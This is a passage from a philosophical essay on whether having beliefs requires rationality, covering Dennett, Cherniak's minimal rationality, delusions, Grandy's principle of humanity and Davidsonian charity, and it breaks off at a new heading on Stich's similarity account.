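Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, considers what happens when the customer points out the boy's mistake. We would expect the boy to look surprised, because he believed he had given the right change, and to blush, because he doesn't want to cheat anyone or seem to. We would also expect him to slap his forehead, because he knows what 25 minus 12 is and thinks it obvious, and to hand over two more cents, because he now believes he owes them and wants to pay what he owes. Each prediction assumes that the boy's beliefs and desires fit together and that he acts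 on them sensibly, and without that assumption the customer would have no idea what to expect.

On this view, the boy's mistake is a gap in an otherwise rational pattern, and his beliefs and desires don't explain it. Saying that he is bad at sums is a comment on how well his mental equipment works, which belongs to the design stance. Dennett had said something similar about chess players. A spectator may predict that a player will forget about a knight as soon as the opponent moves the queen. Dennett regarded such predictions as rough generalisations about human weakness, which a rigorous science would restate in terms of design or physics.

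It is also hard to say what the boy believed about the subtraction. If he believed that 25 minus 12 is 11, he should agree that 11 plus 12 is 25, but he would probably deny it. If he believed that the answer was 13, he had no honest reason to hand over 11. Perhaps he had no definite belief about it. In that case Dennett is right that a description in terms of beliefs breaks down, at least on this point.

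But Dennett's explanation of the boy's surprise depends on the boy believing he had given the right change. The boy reached that belief by bad arithmetic, though he had the coins in front of him and knew enough to do better. So Dennett, too, ascribes a belief that a perfectly rational boy wouldn't have had, and finds it useful for predicting what the boy will do. The reply does show that the customer can make sense of the mistake only because the boy gets so much else right. That supports Ludwig's requirement that believers be largely rational, but not the requirement that they be perfectly rational.

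In the same essay, Dennett denies that being rational means believing every consequence of one's beliefs, or even being perfectly consistent. He uses "rational" as a general term of approval for good thinking and doesn't define it by any formal theory. On this usage, the astronaut and Oscar no longer count against step 2, but the step is much harder to apply. Stich asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory that swirling matter carries the planets around, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there. If there is no clear way to answer such questions, a psychologist can't use step 2 to determine which experimental results are impossible.

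Dennett's separate argument from natural selection can't make rationality part of the definition of belief, because its premises concern only what evolution favours.

### Ascribing a delusion in 22 countries

Dennett and Stich both rely on their own sense of what people would naturally say about a mistaken reasoner. Stich later helped collect evidence on a related question. People with the Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone they love, yet some of them go on living with the supposed impostor as before. Several philosophers had held that ordinary people wouldn't call such a patient's claim a belief, because the patient's conduct doesn't match it.

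Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, tested that claim on 5,788 people in 22 countries and 17 languages. Participants read about Don, who suffers a brain injury in a car accident. He recovers his speech, his intelligence and nearly all his social skills, but he tells his friends, family and doctors that an imposter has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version of the story, he refuses to eat, go to the cinema or share a bed with her. In the other, he still does all three. Each participant read one version and chose between "Don believes that Katherine is an imposter" and "Don does not believe that Katherine is an imposter".

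After excluding 234 people who misremembered what Don had said, the researchers found that 91% ascribed the belief to him when his conduct matched his words, and 80% when it didn't. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 samples, and small in 14 of those. It was largest in Guangzhou, China, at 34 percentage points, followed by Mongolia at 27. When Don's conduct didn't match his words, participants in Iran were divided, and only a slim majority in Guangzhou ascribed the belief to him.

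Rose and colleagues conclude that people ascribe a belief to anyone who sincerely asserts it, and consider the person's other behaviour only when there is no sincere assertion. The data fit this rule only roughly, because if participants had all disregarded Don's conduct, there would have been no drop from 91% to 80%. Some participants may have taken his conduct as a sign that he wasn't sincere, which the rule allows. All 25 English speakers whom the researchers asked informally thought Don was probably sincere, but the main questionnaire didn't ask about his sincerity.

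The comparison between the two versions is only indirect evidence about rationality, because a charitable reader can make Don's conduct consistent with his words by supposing he has grown fond of the impostor or has nowhere else to go. The 91% figure seems more relevant to the conceptual argument. Dennett's list of avowals that admit no coherent description includes those that the available evidence strongly disconfirms, and Don's claim about Katherine is surely one of them. Yet most people readily said that he believed it, though they could have said that he didn't.

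How much this matters depends on what the conceptual argument is about. If it is about the ordinary concept of belief, the way competent speakers use the word is good evidence, and many speakers in many places are better evidence than a few philosophers. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because people can misapply their own concepts. Most people who read about Linda ranked a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, but nobody infers that the concept of probability permits this. Many withdrew the answer after hearing an explanation. Rose and colleagues didn't ask whether their participants would keep their answers after hearing the case against calling Don's state a belief.

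People may also have more than one ordinary concept of belief. In *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo report three studies of 1,843 adults in the United States. They distinguish beliefs that serve mainly to track the truth from beliefs that serve mainly other purposes, such as showing loyalty to a group. For example, one person might expect a Republican to win the next election after studying the polls, and another because of what it means to be a good Republican. Participants ascribed the two kinds of belief in different circumstances and drew different predictions from them, even when the content and degree of certainty were the same. If people apply looser standards to beliefs that don't aim at truth, some of those who said that Don "believes" his wife is an impostor may not have meant the kind of belief the conceptual argument is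 about.

If the argument is instead about which concept of belief a science of the mind should use, a survey has much less bearing on it, just as biologists didn't survey sailors to decide whether whales are fish. Dennett could accept every figure in the study and still propose to reserve "belief" for states that fit into a rational pattern. He would then have to show that psychologists can explain and predict more with his notion than with the ordinary one, including the results of experiments on reasoning.

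Don is also a fairly normal man apart from what he says about Katherine, and the participants could rely on that when they decided what he believed. They did not have to consider a creature that reasons badly about everything.

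## Minimal rationality as a condition for having beliefs

Cherniak uses a Sherlock Holmes story to ask how rational a creature must be before anyone can predict its behaviour from its beliefs and desires. In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "Fire!", and then watches where she goes. The trick works only if she believes that smoke means fire and that fire destroys photographs, and wants to save this one. She has to put these together, but she needn't be good at logic in general.

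### Cherniak's conditions

Cherniak calls an action apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. Rushing to the photograph is apparently appropriate even though there is no fire. He then states three conditions for an agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires, each in an ideal and a minimal version.

| Condition | Ideal version | Minimal version |
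|---|---|---|
| General | The agent would undertake all apparently appropriate actions | The agent would attempt some of these actions, but not necessarily all |
| Inference | The agent would make all the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate | The agent would make some of these inferences, but not necessarily all |
| Consistency | The agent would eliminate any inconsistency that arose in its beliefs | There are some inconsistencies, but not necessarily all, that the agent would eliminate if they arose |

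The other two minimal conditions follow from the general one. Suppose a woman who lives below a dam believes that it is raining and that if it rains, the dam will break. If she could never infer that the dam will break, these beliefs would never lead her to flee. And if she could hold any number of inconsistent beliefs without giving any up, an observer could never expect her to act on the belief that the dam will break, because she might just as well act on a belief that it won't.

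Requiring only "some" appropriate actions is too weak, because a creature that moves at random will, given enough time, do something appropriate to any set of beliefs. Cherniak therefore also requires an agent to refrain from enough of the inappropriate actions. The agent's inferences must be useful, too. Someone who only ever deduced "p and p" from p, then "p and p and p", and so on, would make endless sound inferences but have no beliefs. Cherniak presents all of these conditions as necessary and doesn't try to settle whether they are sufficient.

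He argues for them by elimination. One extreme is the theory that people believe exactly what they would assent to, whatever they infer or do. On that theory, knowing what Holmes's opponent believes wouldn't help anyone predict where she will run. The other extreme, the ideal general condition, implies that she has no beliefs if she is ever forgetful or careless. People do successfully predict each other by ascribing beliefs, so the right condition must lie in between.

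### Why finite creatures cannot meet the ideal

Every belief has infinitely many logical consequences, most of them too long to state in a lifetime. The ideal inference condition requires a believer to infer only the useful ones, but even those can be arbitrarily hard to infer. When Cherniak wrote, many people had spent their lives wanting to know whether the axioms of arithmetic imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. None of them had found out, but nobody concluded from this that they didn't believe the axioms.

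Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, points out that standard models of rationality require more than any computer could do. They require an agent to be able to tell whether any given sentence follows from any given premises in predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some". Church's theorem shows that no step-by-step procedure can do this in every case.

We can in principle check whether a set of beliefs is consistent if they are built from simple propositions using only "and", "or", "not" and "if". We list every combination of truth and falsity for the simple propositions and look for one that makes all the beliefs true. Suppose the woman below the dam also believes that the dam won't break.

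| It is raining | The dam will break | Which of her three beliefs are false on this line |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | "The dam won't break" |
| true | false | "If it rains, the dam will break" |
| false | true | "It is raining" and "The dam won't break" |
| false | false | "It is raining" |

At least one of the three beliefs is false on every line of the truth table, so they are inconsistent. A truth table for two simple propositions has four lines, and each further proposition doubles the number. With 138 independent propositions, the table has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

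Cherniak imagines an ideal computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. He takes the proton to be 10⁻¹³ cm wide and lets the computer run for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe. Light crosses that distance in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the computer checks 3 × 10²³ lines a second. In 20 billion years, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, it checks 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines, just over half the table for 138 propositions. On his own figures, Cherniak is therefore right that the computer could not finish this table, although it could finish the one for 137 propositions.

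Physicists now put the age of the universe at 13.8 billion years and the width of the proton at about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ cm. These figures lower the limit to 135, which makes no difference to the argument. Cherniak's rough estimate is that a human mind holds about 100,000 items of general knowledge.

The example assumes a crude method. Modern programs for this task skip most of the table and can often handle many thousands of propositions, though they fail on some much smaller problems. A creature could also stay consistent by very rarely forming new beliefs. So the calculation shows that nobody can keep a rich set of beliefs consistent by brute force, but not how much a cleverer method could achieve.

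Cherniak also argues that a finite creature would be irrational even to try to meet the ideal. The woman below the dam, for example, has more important things to do than check all her other beliefs for contradictions.

The ideal of rationality is harder to defend as a harmless simplification than the physicist's ideal gas, because real gases behave roughly like ideal ones. When finding the best action would be as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture, there is no reason to expect people to choose it more often than chance. Cherniak thinks the ideal is often more like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once wrongly thought burning things gave off. *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (Hooker, 1994) examines his arguments using a similar distinction, between reversible simplifications that only change quantities and irreversible ones.

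### Where the threshold lies

Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard of rationality below perfection. Cherniak answers that the creature's psychology can. Some inferences are easier for people than others, and an interpreter expects people to make the easy ones. If an inference would take a person longer than the universe will last, failing to make it doesn't count against that person's having beliefs.

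The minimal standard also depends on what a person has in mind at the time, and it is stricter for beliefs they are actively considering. Suppose a man believes that the landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet, and also that he is playing the trumpet. If he is thinking about both and still can't see that the landlord will be angry, something is very wrong with him. If he hasn't thought of the two together, he is only being absent-minded.

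This gives an interpreter a way to weigh failures of reasoning, but no limit on how many a creature can make and still have beliefs. Cherniak accepts that the threshold is vague but thinks vague concepts can still be useful. For example, we can warn a visitor that an antique chair is fragile without knowing the exact weight that would break it. Under his own condition, a creature that moves at random has no beliefs, and neither does one that only deduces "p and p".

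Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, agree that the threshold needn't be precise, but say that the condition risks becoming empty without some account of where the threshold lies. They discuss an answer from David Lewis, that people must be rational enough for everyday psychology to predict and explain what they do. But the results of experiments on reasoning surprised people, so people seem to reason less well than everyday psychology predicts. Lewis can reply that people need only fit everyday psychology approximately.

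But both Cherniak and Lewis base the standard partly on ordinary human performance. Cherniak adjusts it to what a creature can manage, and Lewis to what everyday predictions require. We should therefore expect humans to meet it, and meeting it is no evidence that they reason well. A vague threshold can separate believers from things without beliefs, but it does not help us judge how well a believer reasons.

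### What Stich can concede

Cherniak distinguishes the rationality needed for having beliefs from the rationality a person ought to have, which he calls pragmatic rationality. Pragmatic rationality requires a person to make all and only the sound inferences that are feasible and apparently useful. Someone who forgets to draw an obvious and useful conclusion falls short of this standard but still has beliefs.

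This is why Stich can accept minimal rationality while conceding so little. People can meet the minimum and still reason much worse than they should, so the requirement is compatible with the experimental evidence of irrationality that Stich defends. Wason's students easily met the minimum, but their finite resources hardly excuse them for overlooking the 7, since there were only four cards.

The minimal condition also does not favour either side in the psychologists' disputes. As Smithies and colleagues explain, followers of Tversky and Kahneman stress that mental shortcuts often mislead people. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby stress that our ways of reasoning work well in the conditions they evolved in. Both sides accept that people often reason well and also make systematic mistakes, so on either view people are minimally rational.

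Cherniak's argument from finite resources may make some of those mistakes look more forgivable. He expects the mind to rely on "quick-and-dirty" methods, which finish in a reasonable time but sometimes give wrong answers. His argument could justify judging probability by resemblance as a general policy. But it doesn't make the usual answer about Linda correct, and reaching the right answer takes only one step of reasoning.

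### Biro and Ludwig's objection

In the 1981 paper, Cherniak left open whether there are particular inferences that every believer must be able to make. According to Evnine's *The Universality of Logic* (2001), Cherniak's 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*, goes further and allows for creatures that find our easy inferences hard and our hard ones easy. Such a creature might do advanced logic but be unable to infer "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet". Stich relied on this possibility when he rejected the fixed bridgehead.

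John Biro and Kirk Ludwig objected in 1994 that the example is incoherent, and Ludwig later restated their argument. The creature is supposed to make inferences that we find hard, using concepts we share, such as "and". But we wouldn't credit anyone with the concept "and" if they couldn't see that "it is cold and wet" implies "it is wet". So a creature that has the concepts for the hard inferences must be able to make the easy ones too.

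A creature that can't infer "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet" at all does seem to lack the concept of conjunction, but this is less convincing for a creature that is merely slow. A person who needed an hour with pencil and paper to make this inference, but saw at a glance that difficult theorems were true, would be very strange. They would still recognise in the end that the inference is valid, so they might well have the concept.

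Evnine tries to show directly that some logical abilities are compulsory. For instance, he argues that any creature able to grasp theories must have the concept "and", whose rules allow one to combine two claims into a conjunction and to infer either claim from the conjunction. He first argues that the creature must have some concept that it uses according to these rules, and then identifies that concept as "and".

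The last step relies on the principle of charity, because the interpreter has to assume that the inferences the creature treats as basic are valid for its concept. An opponent of charity could reject this assumption, though it is hard to say what else the concept could be.

Even if Biro and Ludwig are right, their argument guarantees only the simplest inferences for each concept. Perhaps nobody can have the concept "if" without seeing that "if p then q" and p together imply q. People make roughly that inference when they choose the A card. Choosing the 7 requires inferring from the absence of an even number that there is no vowel, and people seem able to understand "if" without reliably making that inference.

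Ludwig has another reason for thinking that the limits are more than minimal. To believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer, a person must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside them, and much else. So nobody can have just one belief, or a few beliefs with no sensible connections between them. This makes wholesale incoherence harder to imagine than Cherniak's "some" might suggest. But a person could have all these beliefs about guns and drawers and still be very bad at judging whether the gun is likely to be loaded.

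### Delusions as a test

Clinical delusions look like a harder test than card problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) quotes a report on a patient with the Cotard delusion, the belief that one is dead or disembodied. She insisted that she had died two weeks earlier, perhaps of the flu, and anxiously asked whether the hospital was heaven. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, a 2015 review, describes a young woman who still held that she was dead after agreeing that dead people don't usually move or talk and that she did both. It also describes a woman who was sure that a man meant to propose to her, even after he told her on the phone that he didn't love her.

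The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that delusions are beliefs, though they are badly supported by evidence and often fit poorly with the person's other thoughts and actions. Like other beliefs, they help explain and predict behaviour. The patient's question about heaven, for example, makes sense if she believes she is dead. Bortolotti concludes that we should be open to giving up the idea that only rational states can count as beliefs.

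Smithies and colleagues set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true: delusions are beliefs, delusional beliefs fall below even a minimal standard of rationality, and all beliefs meet that standard. Bortolotti rejects the last claim. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft deny that delusions are beliefs, and take them to be imaginings that the person mistakes for beliefs.

Brendan Maher thought that delusions are reasonable responses to strange experiences, and so meet the minimal standard of rationality. A man with the Capgras delusion, for example, may recognise his wife's face without the usual emotional response and conclude that she is an impostor. But damage to one part of the frontal lobes also weakens this response, and those patients don't develop the delusion, so something besides the experience must be going wrong in Capgras.

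Smithies and colleagues think Bortolotti's evidence counts against her conclusion. She classes delusions as beliefs because they connect with other beliefs, respond somewhat to evidence and show up in behaviour. But a state that recognisably does all this is already minimally rational. They mention a patient with the Cotard delusion who, convinced of being dead, concluded from the heat on a visit to South Africa that this must be hell. The inference isn't bad, though the belief it starts from is absurd. Bortolotti herself says that delusions differ only in degree from everyday irrational beliefs, such as superstitions. If superstitious people meet the minimal standard, deluded people may well meet it too.

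Cherniak could also make an even simpler reply, that his conditions apply to a person's whole set of beliefs and require only some useful inferences from it. Someone who makes no sensible use of one delusion can still meet them by reasoning well about other things, such as a bus timetable. In *Derationalizing Delusions*, Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson object to models that explain delusions by a general impairment of reasoning, partly because ordinary social processes can produce equally irrational beliefs. If they are right, a delusion may be weak evidence of how the person reasons about other things.

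Some recent writers require a minimum of rationality for each belief separately, which makes delusions a more serious test. Ganapini's *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs* discusses a proposal by Grace Helton and Carolina Flores that to have a belief, a person must at least be *able* to revise it in the light of evidence. Flores compares this to the ability to run ten kilometres in 40 minutes, which a runner can have even if they fail to do so when tired or injured. Similarly, strong bodily sensations or motives might stop a deluded person who is able to respond to evidence from doing so.

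Ganapini replies that some conditions temporarily remove the ability itself. A severely depressed man may be unable to take in evidence that people love him, but he still believes they don't. Ganapini proposes instead that a state is a belief only if the person, on noticing that it conflicts with their other attitudes, is moved to resolve the conflict. The Cotard patient's question about heaven might be an attempt to do this, since a dead person's ability to talk is less puzzling if she is in heaven. The young woman who admitted that she moved and talked is a harder case for this proposal, unless she felt some need to explain it.

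Smithies and colleagues deny that having beliefs requires any minimum of rationality, but they rely on an imaginary case rather than clinical ones. They describe a man who feels utterly convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife, though this conviction plays no sensible part in what he infers, says or does. They then imagine that all his convictions are like this, and then that his whole species is like him. They think these creatures would still have beliefs, because being disposed to feel convinced of something is enough for believing it.

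Cherniak's argument doesn't directly answer this, because it concerns beliefs that an observer can use to predict behaviour, and no observer could use these. But if the man's feeling has no sensible connection with any of his other thoughts or with his behaviour, it is unclear what would make it a conviction about his wife rather than about the weather. Smithies and colleagues suggest that the content depends on what the conviction feels like, and perhaps also on its causal links to the outside world, but they don't develop a theory of how. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the imagined creatures believe anything in particular or just have a feeling of certainty.

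## The principle of humanity and expected human errors

Minimal rationality is a condition for having any beliefs, but it seldom determines which beliefs an interpreter should ascribe. Rival interpretations of the same person will usually each credit them with some useful inferences. An interpreter who doesn't simply choose the one that makes the person right most often needs another rule for choosing. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity, under which the interpreter ascribes attitudes that a human being could intelligibly have in the person's circumstances, including errors.

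### Why the pattern should resemble our own

Joel Gibson explains that Grandy started from Quine, whom he took to be telling translators to agree with speakers about obvious truths as far as possible. Grandy thought this advice correct but not general enough. Obviousness comes in degrees, and it depends on speakers' attention, expectations and past experience. A train's cancellation is obvious to someone facing the departures board but not to someone still in a taxi.

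Grandy argues mainly from the purpose of interpretation. We translate people's words to find out what they believe and want, so that we can explain and predict what they do. Grandy thinks we do this by using ourselves as the model. We imagine having some of the person's beliefs and desires, and consider what we would do. Nobody calculates the person's next action with mathematical decision theory, though that might be possible given a complete list of their beliefs and desires. Using ourselves as the model works only if the person's attitudes are connected roughly as ours are, so Grandy requires "the imputed pattern of relations among beliefs, desires, and the world" to be as similar to our own as possible.

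Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, illustrates this with two translations of what a bridegroom says. In the first, he wants to dance with his bride but believes he will look clumsy. We can guess that he will dance anyway, because we know how much the occasion matters. In the second, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. These attitudes are consistent, but we have no idea what he will do, or even whether he wants Leeds to win. Grandy would reject the second translation because it is useless for prediction.

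### The party and the flat earth

In Grandy's example, a guest called Paul has just come to a party and remarks that "the man with a martini" is a philosopher. The man in front of Paul is holding a martini glass but isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, out of Paul's sight.

An interpreter who wants Paul's statement to be true should take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy thinks it is better to credit Paul with "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth". In Paul's place, we might easily mistake the man in front of us for a philosopher, but we would have no beliefs about a man we had never seen or heard of. Grandy bases this on the general principle that people form beliefs about physical objects with which they have had some causal contact, however indirect. The two interpretations also lead to different predictions. If Paul wants to talk philosophy,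 he will walk up to the man in front of him rather than go out to the garden.

This is a good objection to maximising truth one sentence at a time, but charity needn't work like that. Jackman's *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (2003) defends a version that assigns meanings to all of a speaker's words together and gives more weight to the beliefs the speaker would be slowest to give up. Paul presumably also believes that the man with the martini is standing in front of him and is wearing the jacket he can see. Taking "the man with a martini" to mean the philosopher in the garden makes one of Paul's beliefs true but several others false. Jackman's version therefore seems to give the same interpretation of Paul as the principle of humanity. Jackman uses charity only to determine what words refer to and keeps it separate from any requirement of rationality, so it doesn't imply anything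 about how well Paul reasons.

The principles of charity and humanity are more likely to support different interpretations when a mistake affects much of what someone believes. Suppose an ancient writer says that the earth is flat and has an edge. The writer may mean the planet by "earth" and be wrong about it, or may mean the lands and seas familiar to the writer, which are flat enough for most purposes.

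An interpreter who maximises truth has a reason to prefer the second reading. Siantonas reports that Davidson even doubted whether anyone had ever believed that the earth is flat. Davidson thought that a belief is about the earth only if the believer is right about many other things to do with it, and someone with a strange enough picture of the earth may not be.

The principle of humanity favours the first reading, because the ground looks flat from where most people stand. We would probably have believed the same before we had good evidence against it, such as the different stars that travellers see in distant places. This is the better answer because, as Siantonas points out, Aristotle argued against flat-earthers and named some of them, including Anaxagoras and Democritus. If we deny that they believed the earth was flat, we have to say that Aristotle was arguing against a view nobody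 held.

### Ascribing bad inferences

Paul and the ancient writer have false beliefs, but both may have reasoned well. The principle of humanity matters to the dispute about rationality only if it also lets an interpreter ascribe bad inferences. It seems to, because the relations among a person's beliefs include the inferences that lead from one belief to another. If our own inferences are sometimes bad, those we ascribe to others should sometimes be bad in the same way.

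Grandy's wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether he had only *good* ways of forming beliefs in mind. Gibson notes that Grandy's principle about causal contact closely resembles a theory of knowledge, which might suggest that he did. But Grandy says nothing that commits him to this, and the philosopher Edward Stein reads him as allowing principles of reasoning that depart from the correct ones.

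In *Rationality and Charity*, Thagard and Nisbett (1983) describe an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky among other evidence of errors in everyday reasoning. Subjects considered two hospitals, one with about 15 births a day and the other with about 45. They thought that days with an unusual proportion of boys were no more likely at the smaller hospital. Such days are much more likely there, because a few extra boys change the proportion more when there are fewer births. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60% of the babies will be boys on about 15% of days at the smaller hospital and about 7% at the larger one.

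A charitable interpreter can suppose that the subjects thought the question was about the proportion of boys over the whole year, which should be about half at both hospitals, and so correctly answered a different question. Alternatively, they understood the question and ignored the number of births. Strict charity favours the first interpretation because it makes the subjects right. On Stein's reading, the principle of humanity doesn't favour it for that reason, since most of us can feel the temptation to ignore the number of births. The interpreter can then settle the matter by asking the subjects what they took the question to mean.

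### How much evidence a charge of irrationality needs

Paul Thagard is a philosopher, and Richard Nisbett is the psychologist with whom Stich attacked reflective equilibrium. They distinguish five rules for interpreters, from the weakest to the strictest:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give the interpretation that they are irrational any special favour in advance.
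3. Don't judge them irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they violate the standards of good reasoning.
4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge them irrational.

Each of the five rules can apply to translation, inference or choice, which makes fifteen principles. Thagard and Nisbett think that the first two rules are too weak to help much and that the last two would prevent psychologists from discovering how people reason. They recommend the third.

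Thagard and Nisbett reject the argument that it is always simpler to assume that people are rational and explain their errors by interference, such as distraction. If people regularly make the same mistake, the interpreter has to keep inventing interferences, and the explanation may be more complicated than one that includes a faulty method of reasoning. Strict charity would also imply that teachers have no faulty reasoning to correct, but Thagard and Nisbett cite evidence that training improves people's statistical reasoning about everyday problems.

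Thagard and Nisbett admit that the case for charity is stronger for choices, because some hidden belief or desire can justify almost any action. When subjects in an experiment bet badly, for instance, critics often say they were trying to amuse themselves or protect their self-esteem rather than win money. Thagard and Nisbett accept that this may be true, but they want independent evidence.

Thagard and Nisbett's examples from translation are less persuasive. They cite John Kekes's claim that the Nuer, a people whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied, hold that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. This is inconsistent if "is" means "is identical to". But "is" can also place one thing in a wider category, just as saying that whales are mammals doesn't imply that mammals are whales. Thagard and Nisbett say that "is" can be taken to express identity here,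 but that doesn't show that the Nuer meant it that way.

The German philosopher Hegel is a clearer case. He wrote that a moving thing is "here and not here" at the same moment, and the context shows that he meant to challenge the law of contradiction. A strictly charitable reading would misrepresent him. But he had reasons for the claim, drawn from Zeno's paradoxes about motion. The example therefore shows that a person can believe a contradiction, but it doesn't show that the person must have reasoned badly to reach it.

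Experiments on statistical reasoning support the third rule better. Some subjects predicted an extremely high grade average for a person with very high intelligence scores. Others did so for a person with a very good sense of humour, though they didn't believe that humour and grades were closely related. In another experiment, subjects read about a particularly squalid case of life on welfare. Their opinion of welfare recipients fell by the same amount whether the experimenters described the case as typical or highly unusual. In both experiments, subjects plausibly relied on a striking piece of information without asking how much they could infer from it.

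The third rule is harder to apply to Wason's cards, since psychologists still disagree about why people choose as they do. Read strictly, it would forbid anyone to call the usual choice irrational until they settle this, which seems too cautious. A mechanic can often tell that an engine is misfiring before knowing the cause. Similarly, some of Wason's students watched a card break the rule they were testing and still denied that they had needed to turn it over. An account of the faulty process is excellent evidence that the interpreter hasn't misunderstood the subjects, but it isn't the only possible evidence.

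### Plausibility and smooth conversation

Roger Gibson responded to Stich's book by proposing to remove rationality from the conceptual argument, so that having beliefs would instead require psychological plausibility, smooth communication, or both.

If psychological plausibility is the test, psychologists' findings can change which interpretations are best. Before the Linda experiment, an interpreter might reasonably have doubted that educated people would rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". There is now good evidence that they do. This reverses the order that Stich complained about, in which a rule of interpretation determines what psychologists can find.

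Smooth communication is a less reliable guide. Two people can talk for an hour about what is "probable" without noticing that one is thinking of frequencies and the other of resemblance. An interpreter who relied on how smoothly they talked would miss the difference, though a few questions about Linda might reveal it. When the two tests conflict, psychological plausibility seems better for studying how people reason.

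### Whether Davidson's charity already allows for this

Some philosophers doubt that the principle of humanity adds anything to charity as Davidson came to understand it. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language*, argues that Grandy's criticisms are sound against Quine's principle but don't apply to Davidson's. There is strong evidence for this in Davidson's work. He told interpreters to accept "intelligible error" and to allow for the likelihood of different kinds of mistake, and he later agreed with David Lewis that the aim is to maximise "the intelligibility of the speaker, not sameness of belief". Joel Gibson suggests that Grandy may have influenced him, though Davidson was already writing about intelligible error in 1973, the year of Grandy's article.

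Gibson still sees a difference between Davidson's rule and Grandy's. Davidson decides which errors to allow by asking how well the evidence supports a belief, and describes the method of interpretation as "epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning". As Gibson understands it, Davidson's rule is to minimise beliefs that lack good support, whether true or false. Grandy's rule, on Stein's reading, is to minimise departures from the way people actually think.

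The two rules give largely the same result for Paul if something about the man in front of him made it reasonable to think he was a philosopher. They differ in the case of the hospitals, where the subjects had all the information they needed and nothing in it supported their answer. Davidson's rule therefore counts against ascribing the error to them, but Grandy's doesn't if the error is a normal human one.

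Davidson could answer that he, too, considers how likely a mistake is. But how likely this mistake is depends on how people actually reason, and an interpreter who relies on that is already using Grandy's standard. So the principle of humanity and Davidson's mature principle of charity are close on false beliefs, but they still differ on bad reasoning unless Davidson stops relying on norms.

### Where the interpreter gets the pattern

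Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter should expect human errors, which might seem to require a theory of human error before interpretation can begin. If it did, psychologists could not construct that theory, because the evidence for it consists of answers that someone has already interpreted.

Grandy can reply that interpreters don't need a theory, because they can imagine themselves in the other person's place. A parent who has read no psychology can guess that a child will look for a toy where she last saw it. But imagination is a poor guide to some errors. Many results of experiments on reasoning surprised people, so they evidently couldn't predict them by imagining themselves as subjects.

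The principle of humanity can help an interpreter establish what people think, but imagining how they reason does not show which of their inferences are errors. An interpreter who, like the subjects, ignores the number of births will easily understand their answer about the hospitals but will think it correct. To recognise the mistake, the interpreter needs a separate standard of good reasoning.

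An interpreter should therefore treat imagination, like the presumption that people are mostly consistent, as a starting point that later evidence can correct.

### Whose pattern counts as human

The phrase "our own" raises another difficulty, because an interpreter may mistake one culture's habits for those of humans in general. *Principle of charity or hybris?* (2008) makes a similar charge against charity, arguing that Davidson's principle becomes a disguised "conceptual imperialism" unless he revises the conception of the human subject behind it.

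An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can make sense of unfamiliar beliefs. Suppose a woman consults an oracle before every journey. An interpreter who imagines only being in her present circumstances may find this baffling, but can see why she does it by also imagining growing up among trusted people who all relied on the oracle and told stories of travellers who ignored it and died. Grandy's account allows this, since he counts a speaker's history as part of the speaker's situation.

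Unfamiliar ways of reasoning are a bigger problem. Suppose the woman draws general conclusions from a single striking case, and counterexamples never make her hesitate. If the interpreter counts this way of reasoning as part of her situation too, the principle of humanity no longer rules anything out, because any inference is intelligible in someone whose way of reasoning leads to it. Otherwise, the interpreter's own way of reasoning remains the standard.

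Thagard and Nisbett's rule allows interpreters to attribute errors that they couldn't imagine making themselves. An experimenter might find good evidence that people follow a method that no one in the experimenter's own culture would be tempted to use. But Thagard and Nisbett judge that method by the best rules of inference now available, and they acknowledge that a readiness to call people irrational "smacks of elitism and ethnocentrism".

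They reply that equal political rights don't depend on equal skill in reasoning, any more than on equal height. They add that assuming everyone is rational can itself be unkind, because if we think our opponents reason well, we are more likely to blame their disagreement on selfishness or bad morals. For example, an interpreter who refuses to believe that the boy at the lemonade stand is bad at sums has to take more seriously the possibility that he is cheating.

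This is a good defence of saying that people sometimes reason badly, but it doesn't show that the interpreter's standards are the right ones. It also doesn't remove the need for some initial resemblance between interpreter and speaker. To discover that the woman generalises from single cases, an experimenter must first understand her answers, starting from the assumption that she means roughly what the experimenter would by "yes" and "no".

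## Ascribing beliefs by similarity to ourselves

Under Grandy's principle, an interpreter should choose the attitudes that make a speaker most like us. Stich went further and made this resemblance part of what belief sentences mean. On his similarity account, when we say what someone believes, we are saying that their state resembles one of our own in the respects that matter in context. In his 1981 paper on Dennett, Stich promised a "derationalized" counterpart to the intentional system, which he developed in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), mainly in the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*.

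### What a belief sentence means

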